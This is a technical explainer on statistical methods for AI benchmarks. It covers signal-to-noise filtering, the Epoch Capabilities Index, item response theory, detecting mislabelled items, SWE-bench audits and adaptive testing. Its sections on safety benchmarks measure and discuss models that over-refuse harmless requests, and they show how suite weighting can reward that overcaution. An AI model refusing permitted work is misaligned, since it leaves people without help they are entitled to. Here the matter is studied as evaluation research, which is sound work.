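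This noise reflects how much a score depends on exactly when training stopped, which the standard errors in the earlier sections do not. On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, the scores of one-billion-parameter models varied by 1.7 points over the last 30 checkpoints. Heineman and colleagues also trained 20 models from different random starting points or with the training data in a different order. They found that the checkpoint measure, which takes less compute, closely tracked the variation between these runs.

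To test whether the signal-to-noise ratio was useful, they took small models trained on 25 different collections of text and measured how often, for two collections, the one that produced the better small model also produced the better larger model. They call this share decision accuracy. The ratio explained 63% of the variation in decision accuracy between benchmarks, while neither signal nor noise alone correlated well with it.

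Next they used the ratio to choose parts of a benchmark, which is the same as giving some parts a weight of one and the rest zero. The 16 of MMLU's 57 subjects with the highest ratios had a better combined ratio than the full set, and using only those subjects raised decision accuracy by 2.6%. On AutoBencher, a benchmark generated by a language model, six subtasks had a better ratio than the full set, and decision accuracy rose by 5%. Ai2's *Signal and Noise*, a shorter account of the same work, adds that filtering MMLU reduced the error in predicting a large model's score from smaller models' scores by 32%.

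The gains are modest. Decision accuracy compares a benchmark with itself at a larger scale, so a subset can score well by measuring something narrow very consistently. The study offers some evidence that the discarded subjects were also of lower quality. An earlier review had found errors in at least 5% of the items in 20 MMLU subjects, and 10 of those subjects were among the 20 with the lowest ratios, compared with about seven expected by chance.

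An auditor would need to adapt the method, because she tests one finished model, and variation between its checkpoints is not an error in her estimate of that model. The ratio also depends on which models are compared, so weights based on one generation of models can be wrong for the next. Ai2 found that ARC Easy, a simpler set of science questions, was among the most useful tests for small models, while programming and mathematics tests such as HumanEval and MATH 500 were more useful for large ones.

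### Putting benchmarks on one scale

Inverse-variance weighting needs scores on a common scale, and raw percentages rarely provide one. A model that scores 70% on an easy benchmark may be weaker than a model that scores 40% on a hard one. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI, deals with this by estimating the difficulty of each benchmark at the same time as the capability of each model. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method. The expected score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ is

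$$\mu_{m,b} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b(C_m - D_b)}}$$

where $C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ the benchmark's difficulty and $\alpha_b$ its slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty is expected to score 50%. The slope determines how fast the score rises around that point.

Models tested on several benchmarks make it possible to put those benchmarks on a common scale. Suppose an old model scored 90% on an easy test and 10% on a hard one, while a new model was tested only on the hard one and scored 60%. The old model's two scores show how far apart the tests are in difficulty. The new model's 60% then places it well above the old one and, if the two tests have the same slope, implies that it would score about 99% on the easy test. Ho and colleagues applied this reasoning to 179 models and 38 benchmarks at once, using 1,324 scores, which cover about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark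 pairs.

The paper fitted the curves by least squares, which treated a miss of one point as equally serious on every benchmark. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes a newer version that also estimates a noise level $\sigma_b$ for each benchmark and sets the standard deviation of a score around its curve to $2\sigma_b\sqrt{\mu(1-\mu)}$. From this one can work out roughly how much each benchmark influences a model's index. One extra unit of capability raises the expected score by $\alpha_b\,\mu(1-\mu)$. Dividing the standard deviation by that amount converts an error in the score into an error in capability. If the slope and difficulty are known, the inverse of its square is the weight:

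$$\text{weight} \propto \frac{\alpha_b^2\,\mu(1-\mu)}{4\sigma_b^2}$$

So a benchmark has more influence if it is steep, if its results are close to its curve, and if the model scores near 50% on it. Epoch AI gives the slopes of two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4 on the index: 0.21 for ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, and 0.08 for WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. If they were equally noisy, the formula would give these relative weights:

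| Model's index | Expected ARC-AGI score | Expected WeirdML score | Weight of ARC-AGI relative to WeirdML |
|---|---|---|---|
| 145.4 | 50% | 50% | 6.9 |
| 160 | 96% | 76% | 1.6 |
| 170 | 99% | 88% | 0.4 |

Each benchmark's weight therefore depends on the model being scored. ARC-AGI gets most of the weight when a model's ability is close to the benchmark's difficulty, but little once the model has almost solved it. WeirdML is less sensitive but stays useful over a wider range. A plain average would still give ARC-AGI half the weight even when it no longer distinguished between models.

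The newer version also uses shrinkage, pulling the slopes and noise levels of benchmarks towards values typical of the whole collection. This keeps a benchmark with few results from getting an extreme weight by chance. The version doesn't pull a model's index towards the average, because its prior for capability is flat over a wide range.

Some outside evidence suggests that combining benchmarks this way is worthwhile. Ho and colleagues compared their capability estimates with time horizons, the length of the software tasks that a model can complete, measured in human working time. The combined estimate explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizons, compared with a median of 62% for the 18 single benchmarks with enough data.

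However, the fitted model treats any scatter around the curve as noise, whatever its cause, so a benchmark gains weight partly by agreeing with the others. Ho and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on the coding tasks of SWE-bench Verified than its general capability predicted, and that Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which involves images, Gemini models tended to do better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. These differences probably reflect real specialisation, but a noise term would lower the weight of the benchmarks that revealed them.

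The fit also treats each benchmark's errors as independent, which causes the problem shown in the example with correlated errors. Ho and colleagues point out that arbitrarily splitting a benchmark into two of similar difficulty effectively doubles its weight, even though the split adds no new questions. Results on individual questions would help solve this, but many benchmark developers don't publish them.

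### Precise scores for the wrong thing

Every method so far gives more weight to precise or consistent scores. The main objection is that a precise benchmark may measure the wrong thing, as the refusal test that rewarded apologies did, or may repeat what another benchmark already measures.

It is hard to tell from scores alone whether two benchmarks share errors. They can rank models alike because both measure the same real ability or because they share an error, such as similar leaked questions. Only shared errors reduce a benchmark's weight in the covariance formula, but a correlation between scores reflects both. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Correlations* reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of 17 benchmarks, and the figure is nearly as high between categories (0.68) as within them (0.79). Epoch AI takes this agreement as a reason to build a single index, but the agreement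 could come partly from shared errors.

For safety benchmarks, even the idea of one shared ability looks doubtful. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, collected answers from 192 models on eight benchmarks with a total of 5,255 items. They asked each available model each question once, at temperature zero, and marked the answers using each benchmark's prescribed method. They then estimated a separate ability for every model on every benchmark, using a prior that shrinks uncertain estimates towards the average. Finally, they ran a factor analysis on the 134 models with complete results to look for a small number of underlying traits, called factors, that would explain why some scores rise and fall together.

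A single factor explained only 47% of the variation between models and fitted the data badly. Three factors explained 77%:

| Factor | Benchmarks | Pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench, AHB, and OR-Bench-Hard in reverse | Models that refuse more harmful requests also refuse more harmless ones |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA, Do-Not-Answer | Almost unrelated to refusal strictness (correlation 0.01) |
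| Contextual harm | AdvBench, Health-ORSC | Related to refusal strictness (0.65), but without the same penalty on harmless requests |

HarmBench and SORRY-Bench both test whether a model refuses harmful requests, and abilities on the two correlate at 0.89. An average that includes both nearly counts one result twice. OR-Bench-Hard tests whether a model answers requests that look harmful but are not, and its correlations with the other two are between −0.67 and −0.77. A model can raise its HarmBench score by refusing more requests of every kind, but this lowers its OR-Bench-Hard score.

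The third factor is less certain. One statistical check supported only two factors, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues say they cannot cleanly decide between two and three. AdvBench and Health-ORSC are also the only two of the eight benchmarks that mark answers by searching for set phrases (string matching), so the factor may partly reflect how the benchmarks mark answers rather than what they ask. The factor names are labels for patterns in the data. Do-Not-Answer, which was built to test refusals, ended up in the truthfulness group, so a benchmark's title is a poor guide to which scores belong together.

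### Weights as value judgements

Consider two invented models with scores known so exactly that sampling error plays no part. The cautious model refuses 95% of harmful requests but answers only 50% of harmless ones that look suspicious. The helpful model refuses 80% of the harmful requests and answers 85% of the harmless ones. If refusing harmful requests gets a weight $w$ and answering harmless ones gets the rest, the cautious model wins whenever

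$$95w + 50(1-w) > 80w + 85(1-w)$$

which means whenever $w$ is above 0.7. Suppose a suite contains three benchmarks of harmful requests and one of harmless requests, and each model scores the same on all three of the former. A plain average gives refusal a weight of 0.75, and the cautious model wins by 83.75 to 81.25. With equal weight on the two behaviours, the helpful model wins by 82.5 to 72.5. The makers of the suite settled the question when they decided how many benchmarks of each kind to include, perhaps without noticing.

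Inverse-variance weighting is unsuitable for combining the OR-Bench-Hard and HarmBench scores because they do not estimate the same quantity, though the formula would still produce weights. After the researchers removed unusable items, OR-Bench-Hard, which tests harmless requests, had 1,318 items and HarmBench had 296. At equal pass rates, OR-Bench-Hard would get more than four times the weight only because it is longer.

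An evaluator who uses the 0.7 weight accepts that one more percentage point of refused harmful requests is worth 2.3 points of answered harmless ones. She might want a higher weight for a model that advises chemists and a lower one for a model that helps patients understand their medicines. With more data she can find out how many harmless requests a given policy will refuse, but she still has to decide how many of those refusals to accept. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues reach the same view and call any combined safety score a "substantive choice" about how to value the outcomes.

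Choosing weights to suit the intended use can make them less arbitrary. Artificial Analysis' *Capability Indexes Methodology* describes indexes for fields such as law and finance, with weights based on how often each capability appears in real tasks in that field. These weights do not reflect measurement error. They suit a buyer who wants help with typical work, but an auditor worried about a rare and catastrophic failure should not weight it by how often it occurs.

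### Reporting the scores separately

When benchmarks fall into separate groups, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues advise evaluators to report each ability separately and to justify the weights of any total they still publish. Epoch AI now offers separate indexes for software engineering, mathematics and cybersecurity. It acknowledges in its FAQ that a highly specialised model may get a low general score despite being very capable in its own field. An evaluator with servers to protect needs to identify a model that is good at cyberattacks even if its general score is mediocre.

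Scoring skills separately requires more data. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) splits the single index into four skills and adds human test-takers for comparison. This version predicted held-out scores much better than a single index did. It also showed that the best models scored above every human group on scientific knowledge but below every group except average humans on abstract puzzles, a difference that a single index would hide.

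However, the researchers had results for only 6% of the possible pairs of test-taker and benchmark, or about six scores for each test-taker. With so little data, repeated runs of the analysis produced different sets of four skills. To get a stable answer, the researchers had to assume that human experts are at least as good as non-experts at everything, and that each new model in a family probably improves on the last. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently. One skill, defined by older question-answering benchmarks, provides almost no information about current models because nobody had run the best of them on those benchmarks.

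An evaluator who reports separate scores must still make a yes-or-no decision, and setting a minimum for each score is a value judgement too. If she requires a model to refuse 90% of harmful requests and answer 70% of harmless ones, both invented models fail. But minimums are easier to discuss than weights, since anyone can see what she requires, and a high score on one requirement can't make up for failing another.

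In her original case, she would therefore keep the 71% for coding, the 50% for security and the 88% for refusals separate. If she gets a second set of security results, she can combine it with the first, weighting each by the inverse of its variance and allowing for bias and shared errors. The developer's 93% should be handled separately, because most of its error may come from the developer's choice of what to report.

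## Weighting single questions and removing faulty ones

A benchmark average gives every item the same weight, even if strong and weak models pass it equally often or its answer key is wrong. Item response theory, which psychometricians developed for human exams, fits a curve to each item that relates a model's ability to its chance of passing. Evaluators can use the curve to estimate how much the item should count, and an odd shape can be a sign that the item is faulty.

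### A curve for each item

The two-parameter model gives the probability that a model passes an item as

$$P = \sigma\big(a(\theta - b)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's ability, $b$ the item's difficulty and $a$ its discrimination. The logistic function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. Ability and difficulty share a scale, which researchers often set so that the tested models' abilities average 0 and have a standard deviation of 1. A model whose ability equals the item's difficulty passes the item half the time. If its ability is one unit higher, it passes 88% of the time when the discrimination is 2, but only 62% of the time when the discrimination is 0.5. Epoch AI's index uses the same curve for whole benchmarks.

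Once the items' values are known, a model's estimated ability is the $\theta$ that makes its actual marks most probable. An item with mark $x$ (1 for a pass, 0 for a failure) contributes $x\ln P + (1-x)\ln(1-P)$ to the logarithm of that probability. The slope of this contribution with respect to $\theta$ works out as $a(x-P)$. At the best estimate the slopes of all the items add up to zero, so

$$\sum_j a_j x_j = \sum_j a_j P_j(\theta)$$

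The left side counts the model's correct answers, each weighted by the item's discrimination. The right side rises with $\theta$, so among models that took the same items, a higher weighted count always means a higher estimated ability. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (Takayama and Shimizu, 2026) uses this equation to explain why models with the same unweighted average can have different estimated abilities.

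An invented test has six items of difficulty 0, three with a discrimination of 2 and three with a discrimination of 0.5. One model passes only the three high-discrimination items, and another passes only the three low-discrimination items. Both score 50%, but their weighted counts are 6 and 1.5 out of 7.5. Solving the equation gives abilities of about 0.86 and −0.86, a gap of 1.7 standard deviations.

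An item's difficulty does not affect its weight. If two items discriminate equally well, passing the harder one and failing the easier one gives the same ability estimate as the reverse, because under the model a failure on an easy item lowers the estimate as much as a success on a hard one raises it.

When all items have the same discrimination, it cancels out of the equation and the number of correct answers alone determines the ability. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) gives the proof of the converse, that items must discriminate equally if the total score holds all the information about ability that the answers contain. Real items do not seem to discriminate equally. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that discrimination varied about tenfold within each of their eight safety benchmarks, and statistical tests rejected equal discrimination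 on all eight.

### What the weights do to a ranking

In *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models*, Qu, Heng and colleagues (2026) ranked models by estimated ability and by average accuracy on seven benchmarks. They used answers from 140 models on MATH-500 and from 2,211 models on six benchmarks in the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking from Hugging Face. The two rankings agreed less on benchmarks where the questions' discriminations varied more relative to their mean, both among all models and among the top fifth by accuracy.

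Part of this result follows from arithmetic, because the rankings must coincide when all questions have equal discrimination. The comparison shows that the weights matter in practice, but not that the weighted ranking is better. Qu and colleagues found that two Qwen models rose substantially in the MATH benchmark ranking when ranked by ability instead of accuracy. They suggest that accuracy may underestimate these models, but confirming that would take evidence from other mathematics tasks.

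Weighted and plain scores also measure different things. If an evaluator's items are a fair sample of the tasks a model will face, the plain pass rate estimates what share of those tasks the model will pass. The weighted score estimates how strong the model is in whatever ability the items share. As with whole benchmarks, an item that resembles few others will usually get a low weight, even if it tests the one skill an auditor is worried about.

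The two-parameter model also assumes that a language model with more ability is more likely to pass each item. *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports cases that do not fit this assumption. Two Llama-based models differed by only seven correct answers out of 5,761 on the reasoning benchmark BBH, yet one was better at adjective order and the other at logical deduction.

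Some of the differences had little to do with skill. On 250 questions about humorous misspellings of names, two versions of a Mistral model got 109 and 113 right. One did about 30 points better when the correct option was A, and the other about 35 points better when it was C. Luo and colleagues then estimated how much of each model's score came from favoring particular answers. When they left this part out, two models whose totals differed by 14 answers moved hundreds of places in opposite directions in a ranking of 1,348 models.

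### How a wrong answer key shows itself

Suppose the right answer to a four-option question is C, but the answer key lists B. Weak models guess, so about a quarter of them match the key. Strong models work out the answer, choose C and get no credit. The pass rate therefore falls as ability rises, instead of rising with it as it should on a sound question.

The simplest check is to correlate the models' scores on an item with their total scores on all the other items. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.84 for one item and correlations near or below zero for two others, which some otherwise strong models failed.

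Truong and colleagues used this correlation and two related measures to rank items for human review. Across nine benchmarks, experts confirmed faults in up to 84% of the items they checked. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, earlier reviewers had judged 88 of 997 questions invalid. The new measures found these questions sooner than older methods, although no single measure found them all. Such faults can greatly affect the top of a ranking. After an earlier revision of GSM8K, DeepSeek-R1 rose from third-lowest to second.

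A sound item can also produce a negative correlation if it measures something different from the other items. If an evaluator pooled HarmBench with OR-Bench-Hard, many sound items could look faulty because scores on the two benchmarks tend to move in opposite directions. The check works best when all the items measure the same ability.

### Comparing two forced ceilings

Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, look for falling curves more directly. They start from the four-parameter model,

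$$P = c + (d-c)\,\sigma\big(a(\theta-b)\big)$$

where $c$ is the pass rate of very weak models, who may guess correctly, and $d$ is the ceiling, the pass rate of an arbitrarily strong model. The two-parameter model is the special case with $c=0$ and $d=1$. For measuring ability, the extra parameters may not be worth having, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found little gain from them on safety benchmarks. For finding faults, $d$ is useful because a low ceiling means that even the strongest models would disagree with the key.

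Land and Bikel first estimate the models' abilities from items whose results agree with the overall ranking. They then hold the abilities fixed and fit a curve to each item separately. Ranking the items by the ceiling $d$ alone works less well, because nearly two thirds of the ceilings came out almost exactly 1, which barely distinguishes those items. The fitting procedure can also settle on a poor solution, as it did for one mislabelled item that got a ceiling of 0.73 even though stronger models did worse on it.

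So they fit each item twice, once with the ceiling forced to 1 and once with it forced to 0. With $d=0$ the curve starts at $c$ and falls to zero as ability rises. Their indicator is the difference in fit,

$$\Delta\ell = \ell(d=0) - \ell(d=1)$$

where $\ell$ is the average log-likelihood per model, meaning the logarithm of the probability that the curve gives to each model's actual mark. A positive value means that the falling curve fits better.

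Suppose that five of ten equally weak models match the key and none of ten equally strong models do. A falling curve can give the weak models a 50% chance and the strong ones zero, for an average log-likelihood of −0.35. The best rising curve stays flat at 25% for all 20 models and rises only beyond the strongest, which gives −0.56. The indicator is therefore about 0.22, and the item goes to a reviewer. If five strong models matched the key and no weak ones did, the indicator would be −0.22.

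They applied the method to 114 models and 20,986 items from seven benchmarks. Four ask which of several answers is best, and three are factual multiple-choice tests. The table compares the method with simpler ways of ranking the items and excludes items with no clearly right answer.

| Ranking method | Mislabelled items in the top 100 | Mislabelled items in the top 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Two forced ceilings | 98% | 95% |
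| Disagreement with the key among the ten strongest models | 89% | 91.5% |
| Low correlation with the other items | 98% | 88% |
| Low ceiling $d$ | 95% | 87% |
| Low discrimination in the two-parameter model | 95% | 72.5% |

The simple correlation does just as well for the first 100 items, so an evaluator with time to check only a few dozen gains little from the more complicated method.

The labels behind these percentages came largely from GPT-5.4, which was given other strong models' arguments for and against each key and labeled the key right or wrong. The indicator flags items on which strong models reject the key, so a mistake that GPT-5.4 shares with many of them would count as a success for the method. Land and Bikel got almost the same ranking after removing GPT-5.4 from the 114 models, which rules out a direct effect of its own answers but not the effect of shared mistakes. When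 they reviewed the top items by hand, they found that GPT-5.4 had detected many real faults but had sometimes labeled a key right when the question had no single best answer.

They made an exception for GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, because they lacked the expertise to check GPT-5.4's verdicts. They assumed that all its answer keys were correct and counted the method's six flags as false alarms. On the flagged items, weak models answered almost at random, while strong ones converged on the same plausible alternative. A wrong key would produce the same pattern, so only a subject expert could tell whether the key or the models were wrong.

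The method also misses faults. Of the 874 items it flagged, 81% (about 710) were mislabelled or had no clear answer. Only 3% of the more than 18,000 unflagged items had these faults, but that still amounts to roughly 550 missed items. The method also cannot assess items that every model fails, because they provide no contrast between strong and weak models. Land and Bikel inspected 27 such items separately.

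Wrong answer keys can also help expose contamination, since a model that was not trained on a wrong key is unlikely to agree with it. One reward model (a model that scores answers for use in training other models) agreed with 78% of the flagged keys, compared with 38% for its peers. Its developers may have trained it on the benchmark items or tuned it too closely to this kind of benchmark. Land and Bikel could not tell which, because the training data are not public.

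### What two audits of coding tasks covered

OpenAI's audits of two coding benchmarks relied on people reading the tasks. In 2026 it reported that 59.4% of the tasks it audited in SWE-bench Verified were faulty, and it later estimated that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro was broken. The first percentage covers only the audited tasks, while the second covers the whole benchmark.

| Audit | Tasks reviewed closely | Faulty tasks | Share of those reviewed | Share of the full set |
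|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 138 of 500 | 82 | 59.4% | 16.4% |
| SWE-Bench Pro, AI agents and a researcher | 286 of 731 public tasks | 200 | 70% | 27.4% |
| SWE-Bench Pro, software engineers | The same 286 | 249 | 87% | 34.1% |

The 138 tasks were those that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, and an automated filter had flagged the 286 as suspicious. Both groups should therefore contain more faults than the tasks nobody reviewed. SWE-Bench Pro appears to have a larger share of faulty tasks in its full set than the benchmark it was meant to replace, and OpenAI no longer recommends using SWE-Bench Pro.

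In SWE-bench Verified, 35.5% of the audited tasks had tests that required details a correct solution did not need. One test required a function called `get_annotation`, a name the task description never mentioned. In another 18.8% of the audited tasks, the tests checked for features that were not in the description.

*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an independent audit of all of SWE-Bench Pro that judged 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable. Much of the gap with OpenAI's figure may come from how each audit defined a fault. OpenAI also counted tests that let incomplete solutions pass, which were the main problem in 4.1% of the tasks according to the agents and 9.4% according to the engineers. Without these, OpenAI's figures fall to between 23% and 25%.

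The Verified audit was unlikely to find overly lenient tests, because it looked only at tasks that a model had failed. Removing faulty tasks after such a search tends to raise scores. Suppose a model passes 400 of the 500 tasks and its 100 failures include all 82 faulty ones. Removing those 82 raises its score from 80% to 96%, but any undeserved passes among the 400 still count.

Contamination can hide a faulty item from the statistical checks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the tests checked for a parameter that the description did not explicitly require, and the model's reasoning showed that it knew about the parameter from the software's release notes. If newer and stronger models are more likely to remember such details, the item will separate strong models from weak ones very well. This high discrimination will give it a large weight,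 even though it partly tests memory.

### Where item weights break down

Discrimination is an estimate, and often a poor one. Examinations for people may have thousands of test-takers, but Fonseca Rivera and colleagues had at most 192 models for about 5,000 usable items. If an item happens to separate the stronger models perfectly from the weaker ones, a steeper curve always fits better, so the item's estimated discrimination grows without limit. If nearly every model passes or fails an item, its estimated difficulty can diverge to minus or plus infinity.

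They tested how stable the weights were by splitting the models into two random halves and fitting the two-parameter model to each half. They took the 25 items with the highest discrimination in one half and measured how much of that discrimination remained in the other. The items kept only 28% of their discrimination on AdvBench and 38% on HarmBench. At 28%, an item with a fitted discrimination of 4 in one half would have about 1.1 in the other, so its weight would be almost four times too large.

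Regularisation reduces this loss. With the same shrinkage towards typical values that Epoch AI applies to its benchmark slopes, the most heavily weighted items retained 68% of their discrimination on AdvBench and 76% on HarmBench. Weights fitted to all the models should be somewhat steadier, because these were fitted to only half of the data.

Solving this problem would take more different models, not more runs of the same ones. In Takayama and Shimizu's simulations, the error in the item values fell with the square root of the number of different models, so halving it took four times as many. Related models add less information than the same number of unrelated ones because they tend to make the same mistakes, so Land and Bikel left out near-duplicates. The share of truly mislabelled items in their top 100 fell from 98% with 114 models to 90% with 29 and 71% with 7.

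Even with 2,211 models, Qu and colleagues could not get a standard statistical package to produce an answer on four of the six leaderboard benchmarks. They attribute this to the package's sensitivity to difficult data, such as items on which nearly all models give the same result, and offer a faster method that did finish.

The weights also depend on the models used to estimate them. Takayama and Shimizu analysed more than 6,500 model entries on MMLU. The average discrimination was 1.93 for questions on high school government and politics and 0.16 for high school mathematics, where 121 of the 270 questions had no discrimination. An evaluator who used these values as weights would ignore almost half of the mathematics questions. But nearly all the entries came from an archived leaderboard that recorded the probability a model gave to the right option immediately after the question, with no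 chance to work through the problem first. Among models that reason before answering, the same questions might have quite different discrimination, or none because every model answers correctly.

The evaluator with servers to protect has no such weights for her 100 private security tasks, because no other models have attempted them. Running even seven models on every task would take 700 runs, and she has 200. She would do better to weight the tasks equally and read them, including those the model passed. She can judge each task before looking up the model's result, much as OpenAI's engineers formed their own view of each SWE-Bench Pro task before they looked at the automated analysis. If she finds ten faulty tasks, of which the model passed one, its score rises from 50 out of 100 to 49 out of 90, or 54%. She can report both figures and list the tasks she removed.

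## Selecting questions that locate a model's ability

Large public benchmarks already have results from many models, which an evaluator can use to estimate each item's difficulty and discrimination. She can then test a new model on only the items that would most narrow the estimate of its ability. How much testing this saves compared with drawing items at random depends on the benchmark, the models used for the estimates and the number of items she can run.

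### Fisher information

In the two-parameter model, an item with discrimination $a$ that a model passes with probability $P$ has a Fisher information of

$$I(\theta) = a^2 P(1-P)$$

The formula comes from the slope $a(x-P)$ that each mark $x$ contributes to the equation for ability. The mark has variance $P(1-P)$, so the slope has variance $a^2P(1-P)$, which is the item's information. If the model is almost certain to fail the item, the slope is nearly always close to zero and the result barely changes the estimate. Information peaks at $a^2/4$, when the model has an even chance of passing.

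Information from independent items adds up, and the total determines the standard error of the ability estimate:

$$SE(\hat\theta) \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{\sum_j I_j(\theta)}}$$

Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026) justify this link with the Cramér–Rao bound in *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*. By this theorem, the variance of any unbiased estimate is at least one divided by the total information.

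The table compares three invented kinds of item for a model of ability 0. Its last column gives the number of items of each kind needed to reduce the standard error to 0.5, half the standard deviation between models.

| Discrimination | Difficulty | Chance of passing | Fisher information | Items needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50% | 0.25 | 16 |
| 2 | 0 | 50% | 1.00 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.8% | 0.07 | 57 |

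Doubling an item's discrimination makes it four times as informative only if its difficulty is close to the model's ability. An item with a discrimination of 2 and a difficulty of 2 is nearly useless for this model. A pass would raise the ability estimate a lot, but the model would pass only about one such item in 55.

An item three units too hard for the model provides information of 0.01 if its discrimination is 2, but 0.04 if its discrimination is 0.5. A highly discriminating item can therefore be the worse choice at the start of a test, when the evaluator's estimate of the model's ability may be far off. To account for this uncertainty, the evaluator can average an item's information over all the abilities she considers plausible. Expected information gain extends this idea to questions that do not concern a position on a scale.

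### Choosing each item from the answers so far

Adaptive testing, which educators developed for computerised exams, chooses each item after seeing the previous answers. Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, set it out as a loop. With the preparation included, there are six steps:

1. Calibrate: estimate every item's difficulty and discrimination from models that have already taken the benchmark.
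2. Start: set the new model's ability to a first guess, usually the average of those models.
3. Select: find the unused item with the highest Fisher information at the current estimate.
4. Score: run the model on that item and mark the answer.
5. Update: estimate the ability again from all the marks so far, keeping the item values fixed.
6. Stop: return to step 3 unless the budget has run out or the standard error is small enough.

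Suppose a benchmark has items of every difficulty, all with a discrimination of 2. The calibration models have an average ability of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. This distribution serves as the prior for the new model's ability and contributes an information of 1.

| Item's difficulty | Result | Ability estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the test | | 0 | 1.00 |
| 0 | Pass | 0.52 | 0.75 |
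| 0.5 | Fail | 0.16 | 0.59 |
| 0.2 | Pass | 0.43 | 0.51 |

Each new item adds nearly 1 unit of information, so about 11 items would bring the standard error down to 0.3. If the benchmark's difficulties were spread evenly from −3 to 3, a random item would add only 0.33 on average, because most items would be too easy or too hard. Reaching the same standard error would then take about 30 random items.

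For a fixed short test, the evaluator uses the calibration results to choose items once, then gives the same items to every model. Choosing the items with the highest total information across the calibration models can work badly. Spagliardi and colleagues ranked models using 51 items chosen this way from a set of human-written attacks on models. The rank correlation with the full benchmark was 0.68, compared with 0.78 for random items, probably because many of the chosen items were informative about the same models. When they instead added one item at a time, each time choosing the one that most reduced the models' summed standard errors, the correlation rose to 0.87. The adaptive test reached 0.91.

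### Fluid Benchmarking

In *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) tested the adaptive method on models in training. They used results from 102 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard to estimate item values for six benchmarks. Then they evaluated six other models at 61 to 94 checkpoints each, using different ways of choosing and scoring the items.

They used two main measures, and lower is better for both. Rank error is the distance between a model's predicted rank on one benchmark and its rank on another benchmark for the same capability, such as ARC Challenge and MMLU. Variation is how much the score jumps between neighbouring checkpoints relative to its overall change during training.

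| Selection and scoring | Rank error, 10 items | Rank error, 100 items | Variation, 10 items | Variation, 100 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random items, pass rate | 20.0 | 16.9 | 29.0 | 19.8 |
| Random items, estimated ability | 14.1 | 10.6 | 18.2 | 17.8 |
| Adaptive items, estimated ability | 10.1 | 8.7 | 10.7 | 6.1 |

With 100 items, most of the improvement in rank error came from the scoring. An evaluator who had already run a random sample could get that part of the benefit by rescoring the same answers with the item values. The lower variation came mostly from adaptive selection. With 500 items, the rank errors of the three methods were close, at 9.1, 8.4 and 8.3, but the adaptive test still had less than half the variation of the others.

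tinyBenchmarks, an earlier method that also uses item response theory, had a far lower rank error with 100 fixed items (9.8) than the pass rate on random items, but its variation was higher (30.5). Hofmann and colleagues attribute the higher variation to the lack of adaptation.

Adaptive selection also almost entirely avoided mislabelled questions. On MMLU, a random set of 100 questions contained 0.75 mislabelled ones on average, compared with 0.01 for the adaptive set. Mislabelled questions usually have low discrimination and so carry little information. The method does not protect against leaked questions, which can have high discrimination.

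The number of items needed for a given precision changed during training. For one model on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, Hofmann and colleagues stopped testing when the standard error fell below the average gap between neighbouring models on the leaderboard. This took about 20 items early in training and more than 80 midway through.

Adaptive testing is well suited to training runs because a model starts barely better than guessing and ends far more capable, so no small fixed set of questions can suit it throughout. But an auditor with one finished model often has a fair idea of its level beforehand and can choose a fixed set of suitable difficulty.

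### Short tests of safety

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tried to predict models' full scores on their eight safety benchmarks from short tests. In each of 20 random splits of the models, they estimated item values from three quarters of the models and predicted scores for the rest. They used the same procedure to predict scores from random samples of items, so the comparison isolates the effect of item choice.

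On HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard, about ten adaptively chosen items predicted the full score with 18% to 34% less error than ten randomly chosen ones. With 25 items, the advantage shrank to between 4% and 21%. With 50 items, random samples matched or beat the adaptive test on five of the eight benchmarks.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues report a saving of 97% to 99% of the cost of the full benchmarks, but ten random items would save just as much. The error of a random sample falls roughly with the square root of its size, so ten adaptive items are about as accurate as 15 to 23 random ones. Saving a dozen items hardly matters for short questions, but it can matter for security tasks that each take an agent hours.

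The benefit lasted longer for an average of all eight benchmarks, where 25 adaptive items did as well as about 55 random ones. For this average, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues reversed the OR-Bench-Hard score so that refusing more requests raised the result on every refusal test. With 25 random items, the reversal alone raised the rank correlation with the full average from 0.65 to 0.82, a larger gain than any item-selection method achieved. However, the new average rewards a model for refusing harmless requests, so it may not measure what the evaluator wants to know.

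They also built a fixed 25-item test for each of the three factors they had found. For refusal strictness, the fixed test had an error of 0.047, compared with 0.062 for random items. For truthfulness, the errors were 0.041 and 0.048, and for contextual harm they were almost equal, at 0.065 and 0.067.

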